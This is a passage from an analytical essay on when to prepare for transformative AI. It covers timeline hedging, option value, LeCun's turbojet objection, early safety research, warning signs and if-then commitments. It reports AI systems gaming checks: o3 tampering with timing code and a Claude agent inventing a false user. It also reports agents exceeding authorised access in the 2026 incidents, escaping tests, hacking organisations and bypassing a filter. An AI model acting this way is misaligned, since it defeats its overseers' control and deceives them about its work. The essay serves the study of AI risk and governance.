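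Ord recommends hedging by giving an early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and an extra year of work would do three times as much good if AI arrived that early, because so little else would be ready. The expected value of work aimed at early arrival is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for work aimed at later arrival. In this example, an early arrival deserves nearly as much attention as a late one even though it is only a quarter as likely. Ord thinks that governments and academics hedge too little, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than hedging.

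People who make that bet give up slow work, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department, which takes years to produce results. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about 1 in 5, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be the best one about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

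That reasoning is sound, but it depends heavily on his dates. If the AI Futures Project is right that there is a 35–65% chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027, a five-year project keeps at most 35–65% of its value, and probably much less. Ord also gives a reason for direct work now that was missing from his 2014 essay. Far fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so each person working now counts for more, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

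If AGI arrives later, it will also arrive in a less familiar world. Nine years ago nobody had built a large language model, and by 2035 different companies and governments may be in charge. Ord therefore advises against plans that depend on the details of today's politics, and against predictions that would discredit the people who made them if nothing happens for a decade. In the interview he gave the example of a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless to start if AGI were two years away but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away. He would rather people specialise in early or late dates than each divide their time evenly between them, as long as they don't all prepare for the same date.

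### What waiting can buy

Waiting can be the right decision when it brings useful information. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. That value is lost if the choice is no longer available when the information arrives.

Suppose a fund can spend $100 million on a safeguard against AGI. AGI could have either of two equally likely designs, and each needs a different safeguard. The right safeguard would prevent $1 billion in losses, and the wrong one would prevent none. In five years everyone will know which design it is, but there is a 20% chance that by then it will be too late to build a safeguard.

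If the fund starts now, it has to guess which safeguard to build. It spends $100 million for a 50% chance of gaining $1 billion, so its expected net gain is $400 million. If it waits, it has an 80% chance of being able to build the right safeguard, for a net gain of $900 million, and otherwise it spends nothing. Waiting is better because its expected net gain is $720 million.

If the chance of being too late is 60% instead of 20%, starting now is still worth $400 million, but waiting is worth only 40% of $900 million, or $360 million, so starting now is better. The two options are worth the same when that chance is about 56%.

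The example makes waiting look better than it usually is, because it assumes that the fund can pay for only one safeguard and that the information arrives by itself. The table shows what happens without those assumptions.

| What the fund does | Expected gain if the chance of being too late is 20% | Expected gain if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Starts now and can't change course | $400 million | $400 million |
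| Waits and learns which design it is | $720 million | $360 million |
| Waits and learns nothing | $320 million | $160 million |
| Starts now and, if it guessed wrong, pays for the other safeguard later | $760 million | $580 million |

A fund that can afford a second attempt should start now in both cases. Waiting would be better only if the chance of being too late were below about 11%. A fund that learns nothing by waiting should never wait. If Ord is right that the uncertainty will last until AGI arrives, anyone who proposes waiting has to say what they expect to learn in the meantime.

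Governments face a harder version of this choice, which the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs the report, which more than 100 experts write with the backing of over 30 countries. The 2026 edition explains that AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that are hard to remove, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may leave people exposed to damage it could have prevented.

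The first edition, in 2025, described two approaches that might ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree on measures that take effect only when new evidence of danger appears, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The first approach works like the international thresholds for asteroids, because people agree in advance how to respond and bear most of the burden only if the evidence appears. It fails if the damage comes before the evidence or if people ignore the evidence. The second approach puts the burden of delay on the developer, which companies dislike, and it requires tests that can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

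### The turbojet objection

Option value gives a reason to postpone work that people could do now. Yann LeCun doubts premise 4 of the argument for starting early, that people can do this work now. In April 2023 he wrote on Twitter that worrying about AI safety was like worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. In another post, which *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* reproduces, he said that without a "semi credible design" people were "discussing the sex of angels".

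By June, LeCun was using a different year in his comparison. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that at a press event in Paris he compared the worry to asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" He said that nobody had invented the turbojet by then, just as nobody has invented human-level AI, and that engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. He added that people who realise a system isn't safe won't build it.

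In an interview from the same year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he made a different argument. He imagined somebody in 1960 proposing to build the first transatlantic jet and fly a thousand people across the ocean in it without testing it first. Nobody would be that stupid, he said, and nobody will switch on an untested superintelligence either. The 1930 argument was that safety work can't begin before the invention, while this one is a prediction that companies will do the safety work before they rely on the machine.

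In May 2024 a researcher who was leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, LeCun replied that people first needed at least some idea of how to design a system "smarter than a house cat". In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field, but he thinks this needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" as well as larger models.

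The history of the jet engine fits his comparison less well than he suggests. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 and first ran one in 1937, so engineers had a design to criticise seven years before they had an engine. Scientists had also studied metal fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated stress, since the 19th century. This early knowledge was useful but not sufficient. Fatigue still caused two Comets, the first jet airliners, to break up in flight in 1954, killing 56 people. Engineers had underestimated the stresses in the Comet's cabin, and learned this only when investigators tested a whole fuselage in a water tank.

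TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's account of how airliners became safe, pointing out that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error. The aviation industry could survive those accidents and learn from them. LeCun's comparison holds only if people could also try again after an accident with AGI, which Russell denies.

LeCun doesn't follow the strict version of his own objection, because he already does safety work on a machine that nobody has built. He told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make advanced AI safe, and he proposed that engineers hard-wire objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that broke them. He thinks choosing those objectives is somewhat like drafting laws, and less difficult than people claim. In a talk quoted in *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" instead of relying on fine-tuning,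 as today's language models do.

LeCun's underlying disagreement with most safety researchers is about which kind of AI to study. If he is right that language models won't lead to human-level AI, much of today's safety research is an example of what Ord calls near-sightedness, because it concerns a design that people will abandon. Otherwise, researchers can already study an early version of the technology that will lead to human-level AI.

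### Scott Alexander's case for working before the machine exists

The blogger Scott Alexander had already answered a similar objection in "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work" (29 May 2015). His commenters mostly accepted that human-level AI would come eventually, but doubted that anyone could usefully work on it yet. According to *SSC Discussion*, a forum thread about the essay, they compared such work to Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945, when he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them.

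Alexander replied that nobody was proposing to write a conscience for the AI of 2075. He wanted people to study problems that would affect many kinds of mind. For example, a machine that learns from rewards may seize control of the reward signal instead of doing the task. People call this wireheading, after experiments in which patients repeatedly pressed a button to stimulate electrodes in their own brains. A machine that maximises expected value may fall for Pascal's mugging. A machine may also follow the words of an order but miss what the person meant, like an evil genie. Alexander would have been very surprised if future AI used neither learning from rewards nor formal decision-making.

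He also explained why people shouldn't leave these problems to successors with better machines to study. A system might behave well while people could still switch it off and badly once they couldn't, so tests on weak systems could mislead. AI might also go from human level to far beyond it within months. Even without such surprises, hard problems take time, and researchers can underestimate how much. The founders of AI planned in 1956 to make real progress on getting machines to use language in a single summer. Philosophers had spent about 345 years on Pascal's original wager without finding a general solution, while the median survey estimate put human-level AI only 25 years away.

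The essay makes a good case that some work was possible, but Alexander was less confident than its title suggests. He was more than 95% confident in each of his claims that advanced AI would come and that its goals would matter enormously, but only about 50% confident in his claims that useful research was possible and that people should therefore do it now. At those odds, the decision depends on what the research costs, and in 2015 it cost little. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists two institutes with annual budgets of about $1 million each, a couple of newer organisations, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for research grants.

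### How early safety work has turned out

RLHF, the training method based on people's ratings, is the clearest success of early work. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A good backflip is hard to define with a formula, so a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, about 900 times. A program learned to predict those choices and trained the robot to make the movements it predicted the person would prefer. In 2022 OpenAI used the same method to turn a language model that only continued text into one that followed instructions. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes RLHF as part of how developers now train language models.

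The table compares this with other ideas from before 2020.

| Idea | Early work | Use on today's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from people's comparisons (RLHF) | 2017, on simulated robots and video games | Developers use it or its descendants on most chat models |
| Reward hacking, a broader form of wireheading | Listed as a research problem in 2016 | Evaluators routinely look for it and often find it |
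| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a neural network | From about 2017, on image-recognition networks | Developers apply it to language models but can't yet use it to certify one as safe |
| Corrigibility, or accepting correction from people | 2015, as a mathematical problem | Anthropic uses the concept in its written principles for Claude, without the mathematics |
| Logical uncertainty and new decision theories | About 2014 to 2017 | No known use in training or testing |

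Some of Alexander's examples anticipated later problems better than others. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program faster, sometimes tampered with the code that timed the program. This is close to his first example. His evil genie is less realistic than it seemed, because language models usually understand what people mean. The remaining difficulty is getting them to act on it, as with the Claude agent that created a false user to get its code accepted. Pascal's mugging has so far caused no known trouble in a deployed system.

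The failures came mostly from research that began with an ideal agent rather than a working program. Much of this work was done by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studied the control of superintelligence before almost anyone else. Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* listed problems such as decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't yet worked out) and how a machine could trust a smarter successor. *MIRI's Approach* compared the work to probability theory. Without probability theory, researchers might still have got quite far with neural networks, but they would have lacked the tools to understand modern algorithms or check them for certain faults.

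In 2020 MIRI said that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it moved most of its effort to public communication and policy because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. A supporter could say that present systems don't test the theory, because it was meant for machines smarter than today's. If so, researchers have no way of finding their mistakes before superintelligence arrives.

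In October 2013 MIRI's staff discussed strategy with Holden Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, Steinhardt wasn't convinced that safety had to be built in from the beginning. He thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later in the process they could add the results. RLHF supports this view, since developers apply it to a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. But his remark isn't an argument for waiting, because people still have to do the research before they can add its results.

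On balance, the record contradicts the strict turbojet objection, because people developed RLHF, a safety method, years before the systems that now depend on it. The record also supports Ord's warning about near-sightedness, since much of the early theory has gone unused. The methods that lasted came from experiments on small neural networks, and they transferred because language models turned out to be neural networks too. They may not transfer again if the breakthroughs LeCun expects lead to a very different design. RLHF also doesn't show that anyone can control a superintelligence, and Christiano himself expects the method to break down.

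People who look back on the period mostly defend the slow work. Ord recalls that ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments ask for their help. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, and he now counts the book among the best things he has done. He chose these successes as examples and doesn't list projects that came to nothing.

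In 2026 an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, reshared Ord's 2014 essay and asked whether the movement should have spent the decade building more funding, power and general expertise. One reader hesitated to question a marked success, but thought the movement still had too little talent and power for the biggest problems. The same reader complained that the movement had several times taken people and money away from activities that were producing growth. Ord had warned against this mistake, but a few comments can't show how common it was.

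### Whether the alarm sped up AI development

Early warnings may also have done harm that Ord's analysis leaves out. Critics, including some who share the concern about AGI, say the warnings persuaded ambitious people to build it. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first major investors, through a 2010 conference that MIRI organised under an earlier name. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an email to Musk that May, later released in a lawsuit, he wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. They and others announced OpenAI in December. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021.

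In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known person warning of AI disaster, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and it suits him to suggest that his opponents share the responsibility. But he was also describing his own motives, and his 2015 email is consistent with what he wrote.

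The usual reply is that AI would have advanced anyway, because it was useful. LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, almost every mobile speech system used a neural network. Image recognition followed in 2013. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 while working on translation. None of this depended on anyone fearing or hoping for AGI. The argument is weaker for the race to build ever larger language models, which OpenAI led, and for the rush that followed ChatGPT. Alarm about AGI probably didn't cause the technology, but it may well have started the race earlier, though nobody has measured by how much.

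Safety research may also have sped up AI development, since RLHF helped make chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Christiano responded to this criticism in 2023, arguing that RLHF had only a small effect on the pace because companies had other ways to make their models useful. He also argued that researchers needed to get the simple method working before they could study where it fails. He is defending his own work, but his first point is plausible, because training a model on good examples written by people also makes it much more helpful.

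Others argue that if somebody was going to build AGI, it is better for the builders to include people who worry about it. They can point to the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, many of whom might not have cared about the risk without earlier warnings. This argument is convincing only if the worried builders act differently from the others when doing so is against their own interests. The worried builders have also given one another a reason to hurry, since each company can say that a less careful rival would otherwise win.

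Ord suggests a kind of warning that might tempt fewer people to build AGI. In the interview with Wiblin, he noted that people have largely refrained from cloning humans or breeding genetically superior ones, even though intellectuals around 1900 would have expected somebody to do so as soon as it was possible. He thinks this is because people came to see it as wrong, and he would like them to feel the same about research that makes an AI system's reasoning unreadable to humans to improve its performance. Telling an entrepreneur that decent people don't build AGI gives him less to gain than telling him it will be the most powerful technology in history, which may make him want to build it first.

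To put the charge in terms of the earlier calculation, suppose the alarm let preparation begin ten years sooner but brought AGI forward by three years. If every year of work is worth the same, preparation gained seven years. But a year of specific research at the beginning may be worth only a tenth of a year at the end, where the three years were lost. The ten early years would then be worth one late year, for a net loss of two late years. The result reverses if people used the early years mainly to recruit, train and choose a direction, because Ord estimates that this work is worth far more when done early.

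## Whether warning signs would leave time to act

Even if preparation takes time, it can still seem sensible to wait if dangerous AI would give plenty of notice. On this view, weak systems will cause small accidents before strong ones can cause large ones. People will then know what they are dealing with, find it easier to agree, and stop or repair the systems before anything irreversible happens. Societies handle most new products this way, which saves them from spending money on dangers that never appear. Waiting would also largely overcome the near-sightedness that Ord worried about. But it works only if people recognise the warnings and do enough about them in the time left.

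### The checkpoints argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) combines several versions of this case from books and the press into a single argument. Pinker's version is the shortest. He grants that one can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer, and writes: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI was trying to wipe them out, and whether they wouldn't then turn the computers off. By 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk himself, though mainly because people might misuse it.

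In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep humanity alive, because it would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off, and people could change their minds at many points before building one. To kill large numbers of people, it would also need access to weapons, which governments can deny it.

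Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument roughly like this:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building the AI, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

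The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions. But people often fail to prevent things they could have prevented, so the case for waiting also depends on the premise that they will probably take at least one opportunity to prevent it.

Having many checkpoints at which to act on warning signs gives less protection if the same cause could defeat all of them. Suppose there are five, and people have a 60% chance of stopping the danger at each. If the chances are independent, all five fail only about 1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that companies and countries are racing so hard that no checkpoint works, and that otherwise each one independently works 75% of the time. Each checkpoint still works 60% of the time on average, but all five fail about 20% of the time. Adding more checkpoints would hardly lower that figure.

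Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint after superintelligence would work. They argue that such a system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons systems, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down. Some of these claims rest more on the definition of superintelligence than on evidence. Skill at trading shares doesn't produce a chip factory, so the physical dependence that Richards and his co-authors describe might well last for years. That dependence would protect people better against extinction than against a takeover, because an AI that needed human workers could keep them alive and working.

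Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint. It works only if people can tell that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they understand little of how it works inside. Commercial pressure also gives them a reason to play down the risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause for six months, and none did. Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies that wouldn't pause when AI earned them little can't be trusted to pause when the stakes are highest.

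The period that matters most to someone who wants to wait is when AI systems can already do serious damage without permission, but people can still switch them off. Sorting checkpoints into those before and after superintelligence leaves this period out. If the period is long, people will get several warnings they can survive. Those who expect AI to improve itself quickly think it will be short.

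### Oren Etzioni's canaries

Waiting is easier to defend if people say beforehand what they are waiting for. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, did this in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. Miners once took canaries underground because the birds collapsed from bad air before people did, and Etzioni looked for advances in AI that would give a similar early warning. He left out victories at games such as Go, because he thought the credit belonged to the human engineers. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a person can't tell a machine from a human in conversation, because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence.

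Of the four canaries, or warning signs, that Etzioni named, the one that has most clearly appeared since is a limited version of the Turing test. He said that a substantive conversation on a rich topic with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, would count, and anyone can now have one with a chatbot. When he told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, Alexa couldn't answer. His example came from the Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a word like "it" refers to. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2023), several research systems had already scored above 90% on them by 2019. Part of this warning sign had therefore appeared before Etzioni published his list, though he was looking at a consumer product.

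Self-driving cars are harder to judge, because Etzioni required human-level driving. Waymo carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, and its researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance. But the cars drive only in areas Waymo has prepared for, while a person with a licence can drive nearly anywhere.

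One of Etzioni's warning signs is an AI doctor that can interview patients, consult colleagues and cope with the unexpected. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers at Google had their system and a group of primary-care doctors hold text conversations with actors playing patients. Specialists rated the system higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors weren't used to working by text, and an actor with a script is easier to treat than a ward full of patients, so this warning sign has perhaps been partly met.

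Etzioni's remaining canary is a machine that formulates its own learning problems, as a learner driver does when she decides to practise parallel parking. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. The same month, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but these figures relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

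One canary has collapsed, and people could argue about the other three for a long time. Etzioni promised that when a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence…*, a point-by-point reply, objects that if the canaries show that human-level AI is near, they can't also guarantee plenty of time. The reply, written when COVID-19 already looked like a possible pandemic, compares his advice to cutting the budget for disease control until a local epidemic has begun.

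Etzioni was right that there would be some notice. In late 2022, ChatGPT made it obvious to everyone that AI could hold a conversation, which was one of his warning signs, and four years later most forecasters still don't think AGI has arrived. In that time, though, nobody has designed an off-switch that would reliably work on a system more capable than people, and companies have spent far more on improving AI than on controlling it.

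Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, points out in Etzioni's favor that engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before self-driving cars and AI doctors could come into everyday use. Englander adds that whether those solutions would work for AGI is a separate question. They would teach engineers something about reliability, but an AGI might have reason to hide its faults from testers, which a self-driving car does not.

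### Why there may be no fire alarm for AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no sign would settle the matter. His essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students sitting alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone tries to look calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

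Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. It has this effect even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Philosophers call this shared awareness common knowledge. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would create it for AGI before AGI itself arrived, because people would always be able to explain a sign away. For example, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, most people concluded that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. Such conclusions are often correct, since the impressive tasks that machines master first tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

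Yudkowsky also cites inventors who didn't foresee their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same two years before its invention as fifty years before. People outside the leading project are even less able to judge how close an invention is, because progress depends on what the best-informed people know. Etzioni made a small mistake of this kind when he tested Alexa.

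Yudkowsky chose these two cases, and many people in AI have made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon, as the field's founders did in their plans for the summer of 1956. But the cases do show that an expert's sense of when a technology will arrive is poor evidence. Yudkowsky tested this on a panel of well-known AI researchers who agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a score of 80 or 90% on the Winograd schemas. That prediction seems to have held for the two years, but not for much longer.

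Fermi's case also shows that people can act without an alarm. He put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought was far too high to ignore. Before any experiment had settled the question, Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter of warning to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and the US government set up a committee on uranium that autumn. However, the government eventually responded by building the bomb, which counts against the hope that warnings lead to restraint.

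In the most thorough reply to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) argues that fire alarms don't work the way he describes. She cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms get people out partly by waking those who are asleep and partly because someone in authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave.

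Grace thinks concern about most dangers grows gradually. A few people risk embarrassment by speaking up, others look into it, and the evidence builds. She cites the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and the early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and says there was no single moment when everyone agreed about any of them. She thinks fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. A reader of *Beyond fire alarms*, a forum version of the essay, commented that there is very little evidence of people coordinating well before a disaster, and that the international response to COVID-19 is evidence against it. The ozone hole is a good counterexample. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals responsible, before the worst damage to health, though agreement was easier because a few companies made those chemicals and substitutes were available.

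Events since 2017 fit Grace's view better on embarrassment and Yudkowsky's better on disagreement. Since the 2023 statement on extinction and *Pacing the Frontier*, people in the field can voice alarm without looking ridiculous. But the signs are still as open to dispute as ever. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics shortly before AGI pointing out that no AI could write a computer-science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and the sceptics point to other shortcomings. Some of those may be real obstacles, which is why nobody can use them as an alarm.

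### If-then commitments

Grace adds that fire alarms don't occur naturally. People build them and write the evacuation rules before there is a fire, when being cautious doesn't make anyone look frightened. If-then commitments apply this idea to AI. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives their general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if the safeguards aren't ready. These commitments resemble the alert thresholds for asteroids, except that developers impose most of them on themselves. Transformer credits if-then commitments to METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government, among others.

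Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. In his example about weapons of mass destruction, the tripwire is a model's ability to give a novice a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer with such a model must ensure that determined users can't get that help from it, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

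Testing for the tripwire directly would mean letting novices try to build a weapon, so evaluators need substitutes. They could ask volunteers to do similar lab work with something harmless, or have a human expert play the AI to find out where advice helps most. Usually they just give the model chemistry and biology questions. These are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when a model gets near the tripwire.

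The size of the buffer depends on how fast AI improves. METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours and that the safeguards take a year to build. If the horizon doubles every four months, the rate given in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), it grows eightfold in that year, so developers would have to start building the safeguards when it reached 20 hours. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, they could wait until about 49 hours. Faster progress requires an earlier alarm, which will more often be false. In May 2026 METR also said that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so a developer who had chosen the 20-hour trigger could not rely on them to tell when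 a model reached it.

If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about timelines because they require safeguards soon only if dangerous capabilities arrive soon, and otherwise require little more than testing. They also preserve some of the option value of waiting. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposed six capabilities that might warrant such commitments. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025.

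Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies racing for large profits, and he thought regulation and probably international coordination would be necessary. To keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones, he suggested an escape clause that would free a company from its promise if a rival that hadn't made one was close to building more capable models. The clause would make companies more willing to promise, but it would also release them when their promises were most needed.

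A company can also loosen its threshold for pausing as its models approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people writing such commitments in 2020 would have promised to pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done these things or come close, so the essay concludes that companies should pause now. The argument relies on guessing, with hindsight, what people would have promised. People may also have good reasons to revise a threshold, since an ability that sounded alarming in 2020 can turn out to be fairly harmless in a weak system. A revision deserves more trust if the company makes it long before its own models reach the threshold than if it has a finished model waiting for release.

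### The warnings and responses of 2026

In July 2026 people got the kind of warning that the case for waiting relies on. While OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage of it. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

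Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. This partly answers Schmidt's question about whether people would notice. They did, but in OpenAI's case the victim noticed before the developer, and Anthropic's disclosure came up to three months late. A week's delay is tolerable when agents are trying to raise a test score, but it would be far too long if they were copying themselves to other computers.

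The companies responded more firmly than Swoboda and colleagues would have predicted, and neither waited for its rivals to do the same. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

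The first round of measures wasn't enough. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because in internal tests it didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's decision to give up a product while racing its competitors is the best evidence so far that warnings can change a company's behaviour even when the change hurts its business.

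OpenAI had been less cautious with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The version of its safety framework that Carnegie Endowment describes allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to "high" or below. OpenAI has since revised the framework. On 1 September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level up, "critical", for hacking ability, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. It kept the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The "critical" rating therefore led to restrictions but didn't stop the release. Later that month the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of an early version with its protective filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government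 tests*, in 29.2% of runs this version attacked targets nobody had told it to attack, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model.

Anthropic had already weakened its own commitment. Its original policy promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the escape clause Karnofsky had suggested. If every leading company adopted the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause. Anthropic did pause some work that summer anyway, so a company may do more than it has promised, but outsiders can't count on that.

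Governments could make such promises binding, but the US government has so far declined to do so. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He may believe that slowing down would hand the lead to China, which is a serious argument, though the two countries did agree in September to open a channel for AI incidents.

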